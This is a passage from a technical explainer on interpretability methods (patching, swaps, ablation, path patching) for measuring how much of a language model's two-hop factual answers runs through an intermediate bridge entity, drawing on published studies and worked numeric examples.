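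They then split each probe into a part made of J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part held only about 10% to 15% of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 two-hop prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers also held the bridge's J-lens components at their original values in later layers, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%, so most of its effect had come from later layers rebuilding those components. A part's share of the variance is therefore a poor guide to how much the answer depends on it.

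They also tested for leakage by comparing the layers at which different swaps took effect. In one prompt, the model had to work out that the animal that spins webs is a spider and then give its number of legs. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, but the direction for "ant" might already contain some of the direction for "6". If so, swapping the bridges and swapping the answers should take effect at the same layers. Across the successful cases, the bridge swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model still had to compute the answer from the new bridge. This is good evidence against leakage as the main explanation, although a small leak could still contribute alongside a real bridge effect.

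Comparing a swap only with a random vector can wrongly suggest that the donor state supplied the fact. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) studied a model that had learned facts about countries as plain statements and had trouble recalling them in a list format. Copying in the model's state from the end of a statement about the same fact restored recall to at least 99.5%, while a random vector of the same length gave 0%. But a state from a statement about a different fact worked nearly as well, and so did the state after "The weather today is", at 98.9% or better. The random vector failed because it wasn't the general kind of state the model needed.

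Patching at a random position tests whether the location matters. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) applied this control to reasoning steps written by the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 in puzzles about made-up entities. Replacing the vectors at a written step with those for a different entity produced the predicted new answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for placing the same vectors elsewhere. Vectors from unrelated puzzles produced the donor entity in 1% to 15% of cases, and patches made after the model had answered had no effect. Even patching the original fact in the prompt succeeded in only 83% of cases. These bridges appeared in the text, which makes them easier to locate than an unwritten one such as Texas, but the same controls would suit both.

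### Texas and California in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues replaced selected features in their study of the Dallas prompt. A feature is a component of the model's activity that often corresponds to a recognizable concept. To find features, they trained a more interpretable substitute for Haiku's MLP layers, with 30 million features. They then computed an attribution graph, which maps how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the output, and grouped related features by hand. One group represented Dallas, another Texas, and another the word "capital". Other groups made the model more likely to output the name of a capital or the word "Austin".

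The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested it on Haiku itself. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting each feature to a negative multiple of its original activation, which goes further than setting it to zero. Inhibiting Dallas weakened Texas and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left Texas mostly unchanged. The researchers fixed the groups before measuring these effects, so they could not have selected the features that gave the neatest results.

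Researchers ran the Oakland prompt and identified its California features. When they then inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered Sacramento.

This kind of swap avoids several problems of whole-vector patching. The Dallas features stay active, and the researchers leave out Oakland's own features. The result is hard to explain if Haiku relied only on a direct link from Dallas to Austin. But it doesn't rule out such a link, and the graph contains one, an edge from the Dallas features to "say Austin" that bypasses Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning "coexists alongside 'shortcut' reasoning" in this example.

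The direct edge should still have been pushing toward Austin during the swap, so the switch to Sacramento shows that injecting California and suppressing Texas together outweighed that push and whatever else favored Austin. It doesn't show by how much, and the result applies to the swap settings, not to the untouched run. The example was also selected. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they use their case studies to show that a mechanism exists, without claiming to know how common it is.

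### Injecting more than the model would

The four-run comparison measures the effect of giving the bridge the value it takes on the Oakland prompt. An injection at several times that strength does not measure this effect. For example, if the Dallas run has a margin of 8 and the Oakland run −8, a natural-strength swap might lower the Dallas margin by 6. The model still answers Austin, with a margin of 2, and the bridge's share is 6/16 of the difference between the runs, or 37.5%. If the response is linear, doubling the strength lowers the margin by 12, to −4, and the model answers Sacramento, although the bridge's share in the untouched run is still 37.5%.

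If the model were linear, the strength needed to flip the answer would be enough to calculate the effect at natural strength. Here the margin reaches zero at 8/6, or about 1.3 times the natural strength, and dividing the original margin of 8 by that number gives the natural effect of 6. Real models are not linear, and a strong injection can push them into states that no prompt produces, so the calculation becomes less reliable the further the strength is from its natural value.

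Lindsey and colleagues found that some replacements needed larger injections than others, and these were not US states. They suggest that such entities "fit" less naturally into the mechanism active on the original prompt. This is another reason not to treat the required strength as a measure of Texas's contribution. The untouched Dallas run is the same whichever entity the researcher injects, so at least part of the difference in strength must come from the replacement.

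The strength of the swap also changes the success rate across many prompts. Gurnee and colleagues swapped named entities in 192 trials, for example replacing France with China in questions about capitals, languages and continents. In the same model, the swap produced the right new answer in 76 trials (40%) at normal strength and 101 (53%) at double strength.

Extra strength may still be reasonable if a direction captures only a fraction of the bridge's representation, because an edit at strength 1 is then too weak and multiplying it may compensate for the missing part. Zahedi and colleagues' swaps on country and company questions moved the vector by only 1% to 5% of its length. For the Dallas prompt they used a strength of 4, which changed Gemma's answer from Austin (92% probability) to Sacramento (89%). But the changed answer doesn't show whether the extra strength compensated for an incomplete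 edit or overpowered a direct route. A researcher could calibrate the edit on the one-hop prompt "the capital of Texas is", choosing the strength at which the swap gives the same margin as replacing "Texas" with "California" in the prompt. That would not guarantee the right strength for the two-hop prompt, but it would be less arbitrary than raising the strength until the answer changes.

### Flags, countries and capitals

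Another solution is to take the strength from the donor run. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, did this in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts images as well as text. They showed it a national flag and asked for the country's capital, so the flag was the subject and the country was the bridge. They chose a set of J-lens directions for the two countries and replaced everything along those directions with the values from the other flag's run:

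h′ = (I − P) h_source + P h_target

P keeps the part of a vector that lies along the chosen directions, and I − P keeps the rest. Each part has the same magnitude as in the run it came from, but the model may never produce the combination on its own.

The choice of directions strongly affected whether the swap changed the answer. With the Canadian flag, exchanging only the directions for "Canada" and "Australia" left the answer as Ottawa, but replacing the values along up to 25 directions per country changed it to Canberra. Across 50 flags, swapping directions for different forms of each country's name redirected fewer than half of the capital answers. Swapping five directions per country, chosen to reconstruct what was distinctive about the model's state, redirected nearly all of them.

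Huang and Wang excluded the capitals' own tokens when choosing directions, which removes the most obvious leak, but subtler ones may remain. The larger set for Canada gives substantial weight to "maple", which is associated with the country but is also what the flag shows. Some of the extra success could therefore come from replacing the subject along with the bridge.

They also ran the swap in both directions, using a gray image in place of a rival flag. Putting the country's components from the flag run into the gray-image run restored the right capital in about 85% of cases with their largest set. In only 15% of cases, the components both restored the answer in the gray-image run and ruined it when taken out of the flag run. Redundant routes produce this pattern, because the bridge is then sufficient but not necessary. An incomplete edit would also produce it, if the information left outside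 the chosen directions was enough to identify Canada.

Across nine vision-language models, removing the components caused fewer wrong answers in the larger models of each family. Larger models may have more redundant routes, or they may represent the country along more directions than the researchers replaced. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Huang and Wang also tested a chain with one more step. The model saw a flag and answered a question about the country's capital, such as which administrative division it belongs to, without being told the capital's name. For Canada, the chain runs from the flag to Canada, Ottawa and Ontario. In 40 cases covering six kinds of question, they changed either the country alone or both the country and the capital. Changing the country alone could redirect the final answer, for example from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica".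 Changing both succeeded more often than changing the country alone for every set of directions they tried.

Changing the capital as well as the country improved the result. It should have added nothing if the country edit was complete and the capital depended only on the country, so at least one of these conditions failed. The edit may have left some information about Canada in place, or the model may have had a route from the flag to Ottawa that bypassed the edited components. The second edit is also closer to the answer, so fewer later steps can go wrong.

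Replacing the model's whole state produced the target answer in all 40 cases. This is expected when the donor's entire state takes over, whatever mixture of routes the model had used. The narrower swap sometimes produced an answer that belonged to neither chain. For example, changing Denmark to Jamaica in a question about the capital's airport changed the code from CPH (Copenhagen) to SIN instead of KIN (Kingston). A study that counted any changed answer as a success would have counted this case.

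### Questions with and without a visible bridge

If some questions use the bridge and others do not, swaps should affect the two groups differently. To test this, Khandelwal and Pavlick divided their examples by how clearly the logit lens showed an intermediate result. They measured this by reciprocal rank, which is 1 for the top-ranked token, 0.5 for the second and 0.1 for the tenth. They counted an example as compositional if an intermediate result reached 0.5 anywhere in the model, and as direct if none exceeded 0.2.

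Most examples fell into two groups, with 82% scoring either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. The type of task predicted much of the difference. The bridge was less visible in tasks where a single fixed shift could take the model from its input vector for the subject to its output vector for the answer (r² = 0.65 across tasks). This supports the idea that the model handles some pairs of facts as one familiar relation. The researchers checked the two groups with the patching experiment described earlier.

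The researchers write a two-step task as g(f(x)), where x is the subject, f is the first step and g is the second. The donor run used a different subject, x′, and a different second step, g′, but the same first step. For example, the correct answer in the recipient run might be the Spanish for the opposite of "bogus", and in the donor run the German for the opposite of "philosophical". The researchers took the donor's vector from wherever an intermediate result was clearest and inserted it into the recipient run at layer 18. They then measured the change in four possible answers.

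| Answer | Example | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| g(f(x)), the recipient's original answer | auténtico | −0.95 |
| g′(f(x)), the donor's second step on the recipient's bridge | authentisch | −0.40 |
| g(f(x′)), the recipient's second step on the donor's bridge | práctico | +0.20 |
| g′(f(x′)), the donor's own answer | praktisch | +0.24 |

The changes are averages for the tasks that combine opposites with translation. Their unit is most likely reciprocal rank, as in the rest of the paper, but the appendix describing the experiment omits it.

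The rise in g(f(x′)) is the main evidence for composition. Neither run would be expected to compute "práctico" on its own, because the donor's task was to answer in German and the recipient's word was "bogus". The answer combines the donor's bridge, "practical", with the recipient's instruction to translate into Spanish, so the recipient must have applied its second step to something that came from the donor. Copying the donor's answer would not explain this effect, though a trace of "philosophical" in the same vector could have produced it through a direct route.

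The rise in the donor's own answer shows that the vector carried more than the bridge. It may have already contained "praktisch" or a representation of the instruction to translate into German. This rise was slightly larger than the one for "práctico", so leakage was not a minor side effect of the patch.

The patch was also much better at removing the old answer than at installing a new one. If the unit is reciprocal rank, a fall of 0.95 means the original answer nearly always dropped from first place to far down the list. An average rise of 0.20 could mean the new answer came first in a fifth of cases, or that it rose to about fifth place in all of them. None of these numbers converts into a share, because reciprocal ranks don't add up the way logits do.

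The two groups responded differently. In questions that went from a product to its maker and then to the maker's headquarters or chief executive, the effects were smaller than for translation. They were still larger among examples with a visible bridge than among those without one. Visibility is therefore some evidence of how the model reaches the answer, but it doesn't settle why the effects were weaker in the direct group. The model may have bypassed the bridge, or it may have kept the bridge in a format or place that the decoder and the patch both missed.

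### Why a flip rate is not a share

Most swap experiments report a flip rate, the fraction of cases in which the model gives the answer that belongs to the donor's bridge. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, obtained 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 on 50 two-hop prompts. A flip means only that the margin crossed zero, so these figures don't measure the proportion of the answer that passes through the bridge.

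Four invented questions show how much the two can differ. In each, the routes' effects add without interacting, so noising and denoising give the same share.

| Question | Original | California in the Dallas run | Texas in the Oakland run | Counterfactual | Flip in the Dallas run? | Bridge's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −8 | 8 | −8 | Yes | 100% |
| B | 8 | −1 | 1 | −8 | Yes | 56% |
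| C | 8 | 1 | −1 | −8 | No | 44% |
| D | 3 | −1 | −9 | −13 | Yes | 25% |

The flip rate is 75% and the average share is 56%. Questions B and C are nearly the same, but only B counts as a success. The answer to question D flips even though the bridge supplies only a quarter of the total effect, because the original answer led by only a small margin. In general, a swap in the original run flips the answer when the bridge's share is greater than the original margin divided by the total effect.

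Suppose every question in a study had unpatched margins of 8 and −8, and swapping the bridge flipped the answer to 90% of them. The bridge's share would be above one half in those 90% and at most one half in the rest. If every share lies between 0% and 100%, the average share could be anywhere from about 45% to 95%.

An unchanged answer is even harder to interpret. The direct route may have kept Austin as the top answer, or the edit may not have replaced Texas. Gurnee and colleagues found that failures in their 192 trials were concentrated where the original entity's direction had been weak before the swap. Swaps of number words failed especially often. The researchers note that the model may handle small numbers without these representations, or may represent them in a way that the J-lens directions don't match.

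Two checks can narrow this down. The first applies the same edit to a one-hop prompt that names the bridge. If a swap works on "the capital of Texas is" but not on the Dallas prompt, a direct route becomes a more plausible explanation. The second measures the margin, which can fall a long way without the answer changing.

A graded measure keeps this information. *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses* (2026) scores an entity replacement by how much of the target prompt's own change it reproduces, including the sign. This score is close to the effect of a swap divided by the total effect. According to the paper, its results are not directly comparable with earlier ones based on whether answers agree.

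Readers can rarely calculate a share from published flip results. When Gemma switched from Austin at 92% to Sacramento at 89%, Sacramento could have had at most 8% before the swap and Austin at most 11% after it, so the margin fell by at least 4.5. Converting that drop into a share also requires the margin on the Oakland prompt and the effect of the swap at natural strength.

A swap experiment that aims to measure shares should report the margins from all four runs for each question. It should inject the bridge at the strength it had in its donor run and report any stronger injections separately, with the margin at each strength. It should also report the margins under the control donors and the number of cases in which the model produced a third answer, since a margin between Austin and Sacramento means little if the model outputs neither.

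## Removing the bridge without replacing it

Swapping Texas for California measures how far the answer moves toward Sacramento. Ablation removes or weakens the representation of Texas without substituting another state, so it measures what the model loses without the bridge. With no particular new answer to look for, most ablation studies report how far the probability or logit of the original answer falls.

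An ablation also needs its own denominator. In the first invented example, swapping in California lowered the margin on the Dallas prompt from 8 to −2. That is 10 out of a total effect of 16, so the bridge's share was 62.5%. Suppose the model responds linearly and an ablation leaves the bridge halfway between Texas and California. The margin then falls by 5, to 3, and dividing by 16 would give the bridge a share of only 31%. The denominator should instead come from a run in which the ablation also neutralizes everything else that distinguishes Dallas from Oakland. The margin in that run is 0, halfway between 8 and −8, so the total drop is 8 and the bridge's share is 5 out of 8, or 62.5% again.

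### Ways to remove a representation

Zeroing sets the chosen activations to zero. This is easy to do, but those activations may never be zero in normal use.

Mean replacement replaces an activation with its average over a set of reference prompts. This keeps whatever the prompts have in common, so the choice of prompts determines what is removed. An average over questions about US cities would remove Texas but keep the information that the bridge is a state. *Bridge Routing Heads* uses this method partly because zeroing can activate backup components. A related method, resampling, takes the activation from another prompt, and researchers usually average the results over many prompts so that no single one dominates.

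A third method is to decode a vector into logits over the vocabulary, lower the logits of tokens related to the bridge, and then look for a new vector that would produce the altered logits.

Attention knockout leaves the bridge's representation in place but stops another position from attending to it. An attention head scores each earlier position and turns the scores into weights with a softmax. Setting the bridge position's score to minus infinity in every head of a layer makes its weight zero, so no information passes from it to the other position in that layer.

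### How much an ablation removes

Zeroing can do more than remove the difference between Texas and California. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put ablations and swaps on one scale. Let t be a neuron's activation on the Texas prompt, c its activation on the California prompt, and m the midpoint between them. Setting the neuron to a value v is then a dose of

λ = 2(v − m) / (t − c)

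The dose is 1 when the neuron has its Texas value, −1 after a full swap to California, and 0 at the midpoint, where its activation indicates neither state. If the neuron's activation is 1 for Texas and −1 for California, zeroing gives a dose of 0, as intended. If the activations are 5 and 3, zeroing gives a dose of −4, because it moves the neuron by 5 units while the full swap moves it by only 2. In a linear model, zeroing would then lower the margin two and a half times as much as the swap.

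Ahmad and colleagues measured these doses in four models that judged statements true or false. With mean replacement, the dose was near 0 on average but not for every pair of prompts, because a pair with a small contrast receives a large dose. The same problem would arise with two-hop questions. To measure the size of an ablation, a researcher therefore has to run a counterfactual prompt.

### Weakening the bridge at the last token

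Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) used the vocabulary method in an early study of two-hop questions, *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*. They wanted to explain why edited facts often fail to carry over to such questions. After an edit that changed the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford, a model could give the new capital when asked directly, but still answered Madrid when asked for the capital of Pablo Picasso's country of citizenship.

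In GPT-J, the logit lens showed the bridge most strongly at the last token in layers 15 to 17, and the answer in layers 21 to 24. The researchers then weakened the bridge at that token, one layer at a time:

1. Decode the vector h into logits, s = W h, where W is the matrix that the model uses to score tokens at its output.
2. Lower the logits of the bridge's tokens to the smallest value in the vocabulary and keep the others. Call the result s*.
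3. Find the change Δh that brings the logits closest to s*, by minimizing ‖W(h + Δh) − s*‖².
4. Let the model continue from h + Δh and record how far the final probability of the answer falls.

Step 3 can't match s* exactly. GPT-J scores about 50,000 tokens from a vector of 4,096 numbers, so lowering the score for "Spain" also shifts the scores of tokens with overlapping directions, possibly including "Madrid". To avoid weakening the answer directly, Zhang and colleagues added a compensating change that kept the answer's probability, as decoded from the edited vector, roughly unchanged.

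Weakening the bridge in layers 17 to 19 clearly lowered the answer's final probability, while weakening a random unrelated token had no significant effect in any layer. In a single-hop control, with prompts such as "The capital of Spain is", weakening "Spain" at the last token made no significant difference except at the input layer. If the edit had damaged every computation that leads to Madrid, the answer's probability should have fallen in the single-hop prompt too. The control is imperfect because the bridge doesn't build up at the last token when the prompt names it, so the edit may have had less to remove.

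This is good evidence that GPT-J used the bridge at the last token, but we can't calculate from it what share of the answer passed through the bridge. The results are falls in the answer's probability, and the published figure sets every negative value to zero, which hides any rise. We would expect a rise if the bridge had been working against a direct route. The editing failure is also ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to deeper layers that still hold the old fact about Spain, but a direct link from Picasso to Madrid would also survive the edit.

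### Comparing shortcut questions with latent reasoning

An ablation is more informative if the researcher already has reason to think that some questions use the bridge and others don't. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, built two such sets for each of eight models. For LLaMA 2 7B they started with 4,728 two-hop questions and looked for three kinds of shortcut:

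- The model still gave the answer when they masked the subject (728 questions).
- It still gave the answer when they masked the relations (1,018).
- Its answer changed when they replaced words with synonyms, which suggests that it had memorized the wording (132).

These 1,878 questions formed the shortcut set. The latent-reasoning set contained only 328 questions. To qualify, a question had to show none of these shortcuts and have a single correct answer, and the model had to answer both single-hop questions correctly and name the expected bridge when it wrote out its steps.

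The remaining 2,522 questions, more than half of the total, belong to neither set, so the comparison covers the clearest cases and leaves out many where the model may mix the two routes. The shortcut label also shows only that part of the prompt was enough for the answer. The model may still use the bridge when given the whole prompt.

Yang and colleagues first blocked attention from the last position to the subject, over 7 consecutive layers in LLaMA 2 7B and 10 in LLaMA 2 13B. At the most sensitive layers, the answer's probability fell by 40% to 50% in both sets, though the effect started slightly earlier for shortcuts. Similar drops are expected because blocking the subject's position cuts both routes.

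To separate them, the researchers edited the vector at the subject. They collected words from Wikipedia passages about the subject, the bridge and the answer. They then lowered the logits of words associated with the bridge but not the subject, and slightly raised the logits of words associated with the subject. They mapped the new logits back into a vector with the pseudo-inverse of the output matrix, which gives a least-squares solution like the one in Zhang and colleagues' step 3.

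The edit substantially lowered the answer's probability on the latent-reasoning questions. The paper plots the relative drops on an axis marked up to 40% and reports a smaller effect in the 13-billion-parameter model. It concludes that information about the bridge is decisive for the answer.

That conclusion is too strong for this experiment, mainly because the figure covers only the latent-reasoning set. If the same edit had barely affected the shortcut questions, the drop would be good evidence of a route that those questions don't use, whereas an equal drop on both sets would be better explained by general damage. Estimating how much of the answer depends on each route requires at least this comparison, and preferably a measurement of both routes on each question.

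The edit may also have weakened some answers directly. If a question asks for the main language of the country where Machu Picchu is, the bridge is Peru and the answer is Spanish. A passage about Peru could easily contain the word "Spanish", and the rule for choosing words to lower doesn't exclude words associated with both the bridge and the answer. Yang and colleagues report that adjusting the weight of answer-related words made little difference, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

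A fall in probability also can't be converted into a share of the margin. A 40% relative drop in the two-answer probability lowers the margin by about 0.8 if the probability starts at 0.5, but by about 6.5 if it starts at 0.999.

### The Attribute Rate Ratio

Yang and colleagues also proposed a measure that needs no intervention. The attribute rate of an entity, AR, is the fraction of the 1,000 highest-ranked tokens at the subject's last position that appear in Wikipedia text about that entity, after the removal of common words and fragments. The Attribute Rate Ratio compares the bridge, b, with the answer, o:

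ARR(b, o) = log(AR(b) / AR(o))

A question is classified as latent reasoning if the value is positive, and as a shortcut if it is zero or negative. In LLaMA 2 7B, the average rate for the bridge was 58% in the latent-reasoning set and 5% in the shortcut set, while the rate for the answer was 38% and 35%. The two sets therefore differed almost entirely in how visible the bridge was.

The measure agreed with the labels for 90.3% of the shortcut questions and 87.8% of the latent-reasoning questions in this model, and results were similar in the other seven models. But because shortcut questions were much more common, a latent-reasoning classification is less reliable than these figures suggest. Applied to both sets together, the measure would classify about 470 questions as latent reasoning, and about 182 of them (39%) would come from the shortcut set.

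Yang and colleagues checked the measure in two ways. First, they replaced the subject, for example changing the Eiffel Tower to Big Ben. In the latent-reasoning set, the attribute rate of the original bridge fell from 58% to 15%. This confirms that the rate depends on the entity in the prompt, but it doesn't show that the model uses the bridge to find the answer. Words about France should become less prominent either way when the prompt no longer mentions a French landmark.

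The second check is more relevant. They fine-tuned the model on text in which the subject and the answer appeared together, to encourage a direct link between them. This made the bridge less visible, reducing its rate from 58% to 27%, while the answer's rate hardly changed, from 38% to 37%. The paper acknowledges that both checks are indirect.

The ratio only compares counts of related words that a decoder finds at one position, so it does not measure how much of the output comes through the bridge. If the bridge's attribute rate is twice the answer's, that does not mean the bridge supplied two thirds of the answer's logit. The ratio sorts questions into two groups, and a question that uses both routes equally does not clearly belong in either.

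### Patching and zeroing in the same chains

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) compares replacement with removal on the same two-hop questions, using three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. For the question of who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, the bridge is Simba and the answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons to patch and separately chose 12 to zero, and changed them only at the last token of the prompt.

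The donor was the first-hop question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", whose answer is Simba. Unlike in the swaps described earlier, the donor and recipient have the same bridge. A successful patch makes the model stop at the bridge and answer "Simba", so it can't show that the model would use a different character to find a different killer.

Patching flipped the preference from the answer to the bridge in 10 of 11 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Patching 12 random neurons never did. The median changes in the two logits were:

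| Operation | Bridge ("Simba") | Answer ("Scar") |
|---|---|---|
| Patching from the first-hop question | +4.1 | −3.7 |
| Zeroing | +2.7 | −5.4 |

Adding the two medians gives a fall in the margin of about 8 for both patching and zeroing, although medians don't add exactly, so the two operations look nearly the same by margin alone. But patching raised the bridge's logit more than zeroing did and lowered the answer's logit less. In Qwen3-1.7B, zeroing raised the bridge's logit by a median of only 0.5. When asked for the birthplace of the painter of the *Mona Lisa*, that model normally answered Italy. After patching it began to talk about Leonardo da Vinci, and after zeroing it answered France.

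The two groups of neurons differ, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the operation. Yavuz also cautions that part of the patching effect is plain disruption. Patching the same neurons with activations from an unrelated two-hop question lowered the margin by a median of 85% to 92% of its original size, depending on the model. The matching first-hop donor lowered it by 152% to 189%, so roughly half of the effect didn't require the right bridge.

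Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each patched group. Between one and eight neurons were enough to flip the preference, depending on the question. In 17 of the 28 cases that the full group could flip, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the preference alone. A researcher who tested only one of those subsets could mistake it for the cause of the whole flip.

### When general damage looks like a bridge effect

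Ablation overstates the bridge's share when it removes something the model relies on regardless of what the bridge is. In Yavuz's other experiment, for example, Qwen3-0.6B chose between two possible capitals for a given country. Zeroing 12 selected neurons lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The effect of the selected neurons carried over to new questions. But replacing the same neurons' values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect.

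This happened because these neurons hardly varied between questions. Their activations typically had a size of 2.53 and differed from their average on other questions by only 0.12. Zeroing such a neuron is therefore a very large dose on Ahmad and colleagues' scale. It removes a nearly constant signal that the model relies on to answer at all, and there is no evidence that this signal carries information about a particular country. A random-neuron control can't detect this problem, because most neurons matter little for any given answer.

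The same concern applies to *Bridge Routing Heads*, though less strongly because it used mean replacement. It looked for attention heads that carry the bridge to the answer, using only questions the model got wrong when the prompt left out the subject or the first relation. In Llama 3.1 70B, it found 70 heads that served several languages. Replacing their outputs with averages raised the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer in Korean from 0.72 to 2.79, which means the answer's typical probability fell from about 49% to 6%. Replacing the outputs of random heads from the same layers raised the negative log-likelihood by only 0.053.

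Across both models and four languages, ablating the chosen heads had 39 to 89 times the effect of ablating random heads. The chosen heads therefore matter far more than most, but the ratio doesn't measure what share of the answer depends on them, or show that everything they carry concerns the bridge. A fairer control would apply the same ablation to questions that name the bridge, and to two-hop questions that the model seems to answer directly. Damage that also appears in both of these controls can't be attributed to the compositional route.

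### When later components compensate

The opposite error occurs when the rest of the model compensates for what the ablation removed. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found this in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family by replacing the output of one attention layer while the model completed simple factual statements. A later attention layer often added more to the original answer's logit, and later MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

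If the same happened in a two-hop question, a bridge that directly contributed 5 logits would appear to contribute only 1.5. McGrath and colleagues warn against concluding that a component is unimportant just because removing it has little effect.

Compensation by other components can hide almost all of the effect of removing one. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main name-copying heads from GPT-2 small in the names task. The margin, originally 2.57, changed by only 0.28 because eight backup heads took over. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

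The researchers found backup heads by measuring how much more each head mattered after the main heads were removed. This recovered the known backups with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40. The backups were therefore specific to the heads they replaced.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much apparent compensation is already present before the ablation. In their true-or-false task, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect. Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 responded reliably to changes in those neurons, and 52 of these moved opposite to the neurons. The directions' contributions changed roughly linearly with the strength of the intervention. This suggests that they already oppose the signal and do so less as it weakens, rather than switching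 on as a backup when it disappears.

Removing the bridge underestimates its net effect if a later component compensates for its absence, but not if that component always opposes it. Suppose Texas adds 5 logits to the margin and a later component that reads Texas always subtracts 2. Removing Texas lowers the margin by 3, which is the bridge's correct net effect. Suppose instead that the later component does nothing in the normal run but adds 2 logits when Texas is missing. Removing Texas still lowers the margin by 3, although the bridge supplied 5 in the normal run. A single ablation can't distinguish these cases. Weakening Texas gradually might, because a component that always opposes Texas should subtract proportionally less, while a backup should stay inactive until Texas falls below some threshold.

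A model may also have other ways to retrieve the same fact. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for minimal sets of layers that could process an entity well enough for the model to complete a statement such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They found an alternative set for 80.1% of the facts in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 82.7% in Qwen3 8B. In LLaMA, the alternative set finished at layer 14 on average, compared with layer 5 for the primary set.

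These were single facts, and Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether models use the alternatives in normal runs. But the result makes it risky to ablate the bridge in a few early layers and treat a small effect as proof of a direct route. Later layers might work out Texas again from Dallas, so the model could still be using the compositional route.

Freezing later components at their original outputs would prevent them from compensating. In the names task, freezing the backup heads after removing the main ones sharply lowered the margin, which confirmed that the backup heads had been supporting it. In a two-hop question, freezing everything after the bridge would also freeze the layers that have to turn Texas into Austin, so the researcher has to decide which later components to freeze and which to let respond to the missing bridge.

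## Following the separate paths from subject to answer

Path patching passes a change along chosen connections and holds every other connection at its original value. The researcher chooses in advance which later components a new bridge entity can affect.

Ordinary activation patching changes a vector for every later component that reads it. If a researcher overwrites the vector at the "Dallas" position after layer 10, the change affects the remaining MLP layers at that position and the attention heads at all later positions. Patching a connection changes only what one component receives from another. For example, if an MLP layer wrote "Texas", a researcher could replace it with "California" in the input to a single attention head, while the other components that read the layer's output still receive "Texas".

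The residual stream makes this easy, because each component reads a sum of what earlier components have written. To change one connection, the researcher swaps one term in that sum:

receiver's new input = its input on the Dallas prompt − sender's output for Dallas + sender's output for Oakland

### Patching a connection, step by step

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) generalized a technique first used on the names task in GPT-2 small. The procedure for the Dallas question is as follows.

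1. Run the Dallas and Oakland prompts separately and save the output of every component.
2. Choose a sender and a receiver. The sender could be the MLP layers that write Texas at the "Dallas" position, and the receiver could be the attention heads that carry information from there to the final position.
3. Calculate the receiver's new input with the formula above. Everything between the sender and the receiver keeps its Dallas value, so the change can't take a detour.
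4. Run the Dallas prompt again, give the new input to the receiver alone, and let the receiver and everything after it recompute.
5. Read the margin of Austin over Sacramento and compare it with the margin in the unpatched run.

In the simplest diagram of the Dallas question, there are two paths:

```
Compositional:  Dallas → bridge site (Texas) → final position → margin
Direct:         Dallas ──────────────────────→ final position → margin
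```

Measuring both takes the four runs described earlier. Both paths carry Dallas in one run and Oakland in another, and in each of the other two, one path carries Dallas while the other carries Oakland. Path patching can separate the paths more precisely than site patching, but it doesn't remove the interaction between them.

Real models have far more than two paths. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream. They give every path its own copy of the input x:

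output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Suppose f₀ finds the state and f₁ finds the capital. Then the copy x₃ feeds the compositional route, while x₂ lets f₁ find Austin from Dallas without the state. The copy x₁ covers what f₀ contributes to the output by itself, and x₀ covers the effect of the word "Dallas" alone. Setting x₃ to Oakland and the others to Dallas changes only the compositional route.

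Each additional layer doubles the number of paths, since information can go through it or around it. LLaMA 3 8B has 32 attention layers and 32 MLP layers, which gives 2⁶⁴ paths, or about 18 quintillion, before counting movement between positions. Researchers therefore have to group paths, and the result depends on how they group them.

### Choices that change the result

Path patching requires choosing whether the MLP layers between the sender and the receiver keep their original outputs or recompute them. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) patches only the paths between attention heads and lets the MLPs recompute, so a "direct" connection between two heads includes effects that pass through the MLPs between them. In a two-hop question, those MLPs may turn Texas into Austin. If they do this at the "Dallas" position,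 before attention moves the result, freezing them would remove the second hop and make the compositional route look weaker than it is.

The result also depends on the replacement input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which the model completed with a number 88.1% of the time. When they added random noise to the input of one attention head, the rate fell to 82.5%, but when they substituted a different number, it stayed at 88.0%. They suggest that the head helps the model recognize that a number came before the hyphen.

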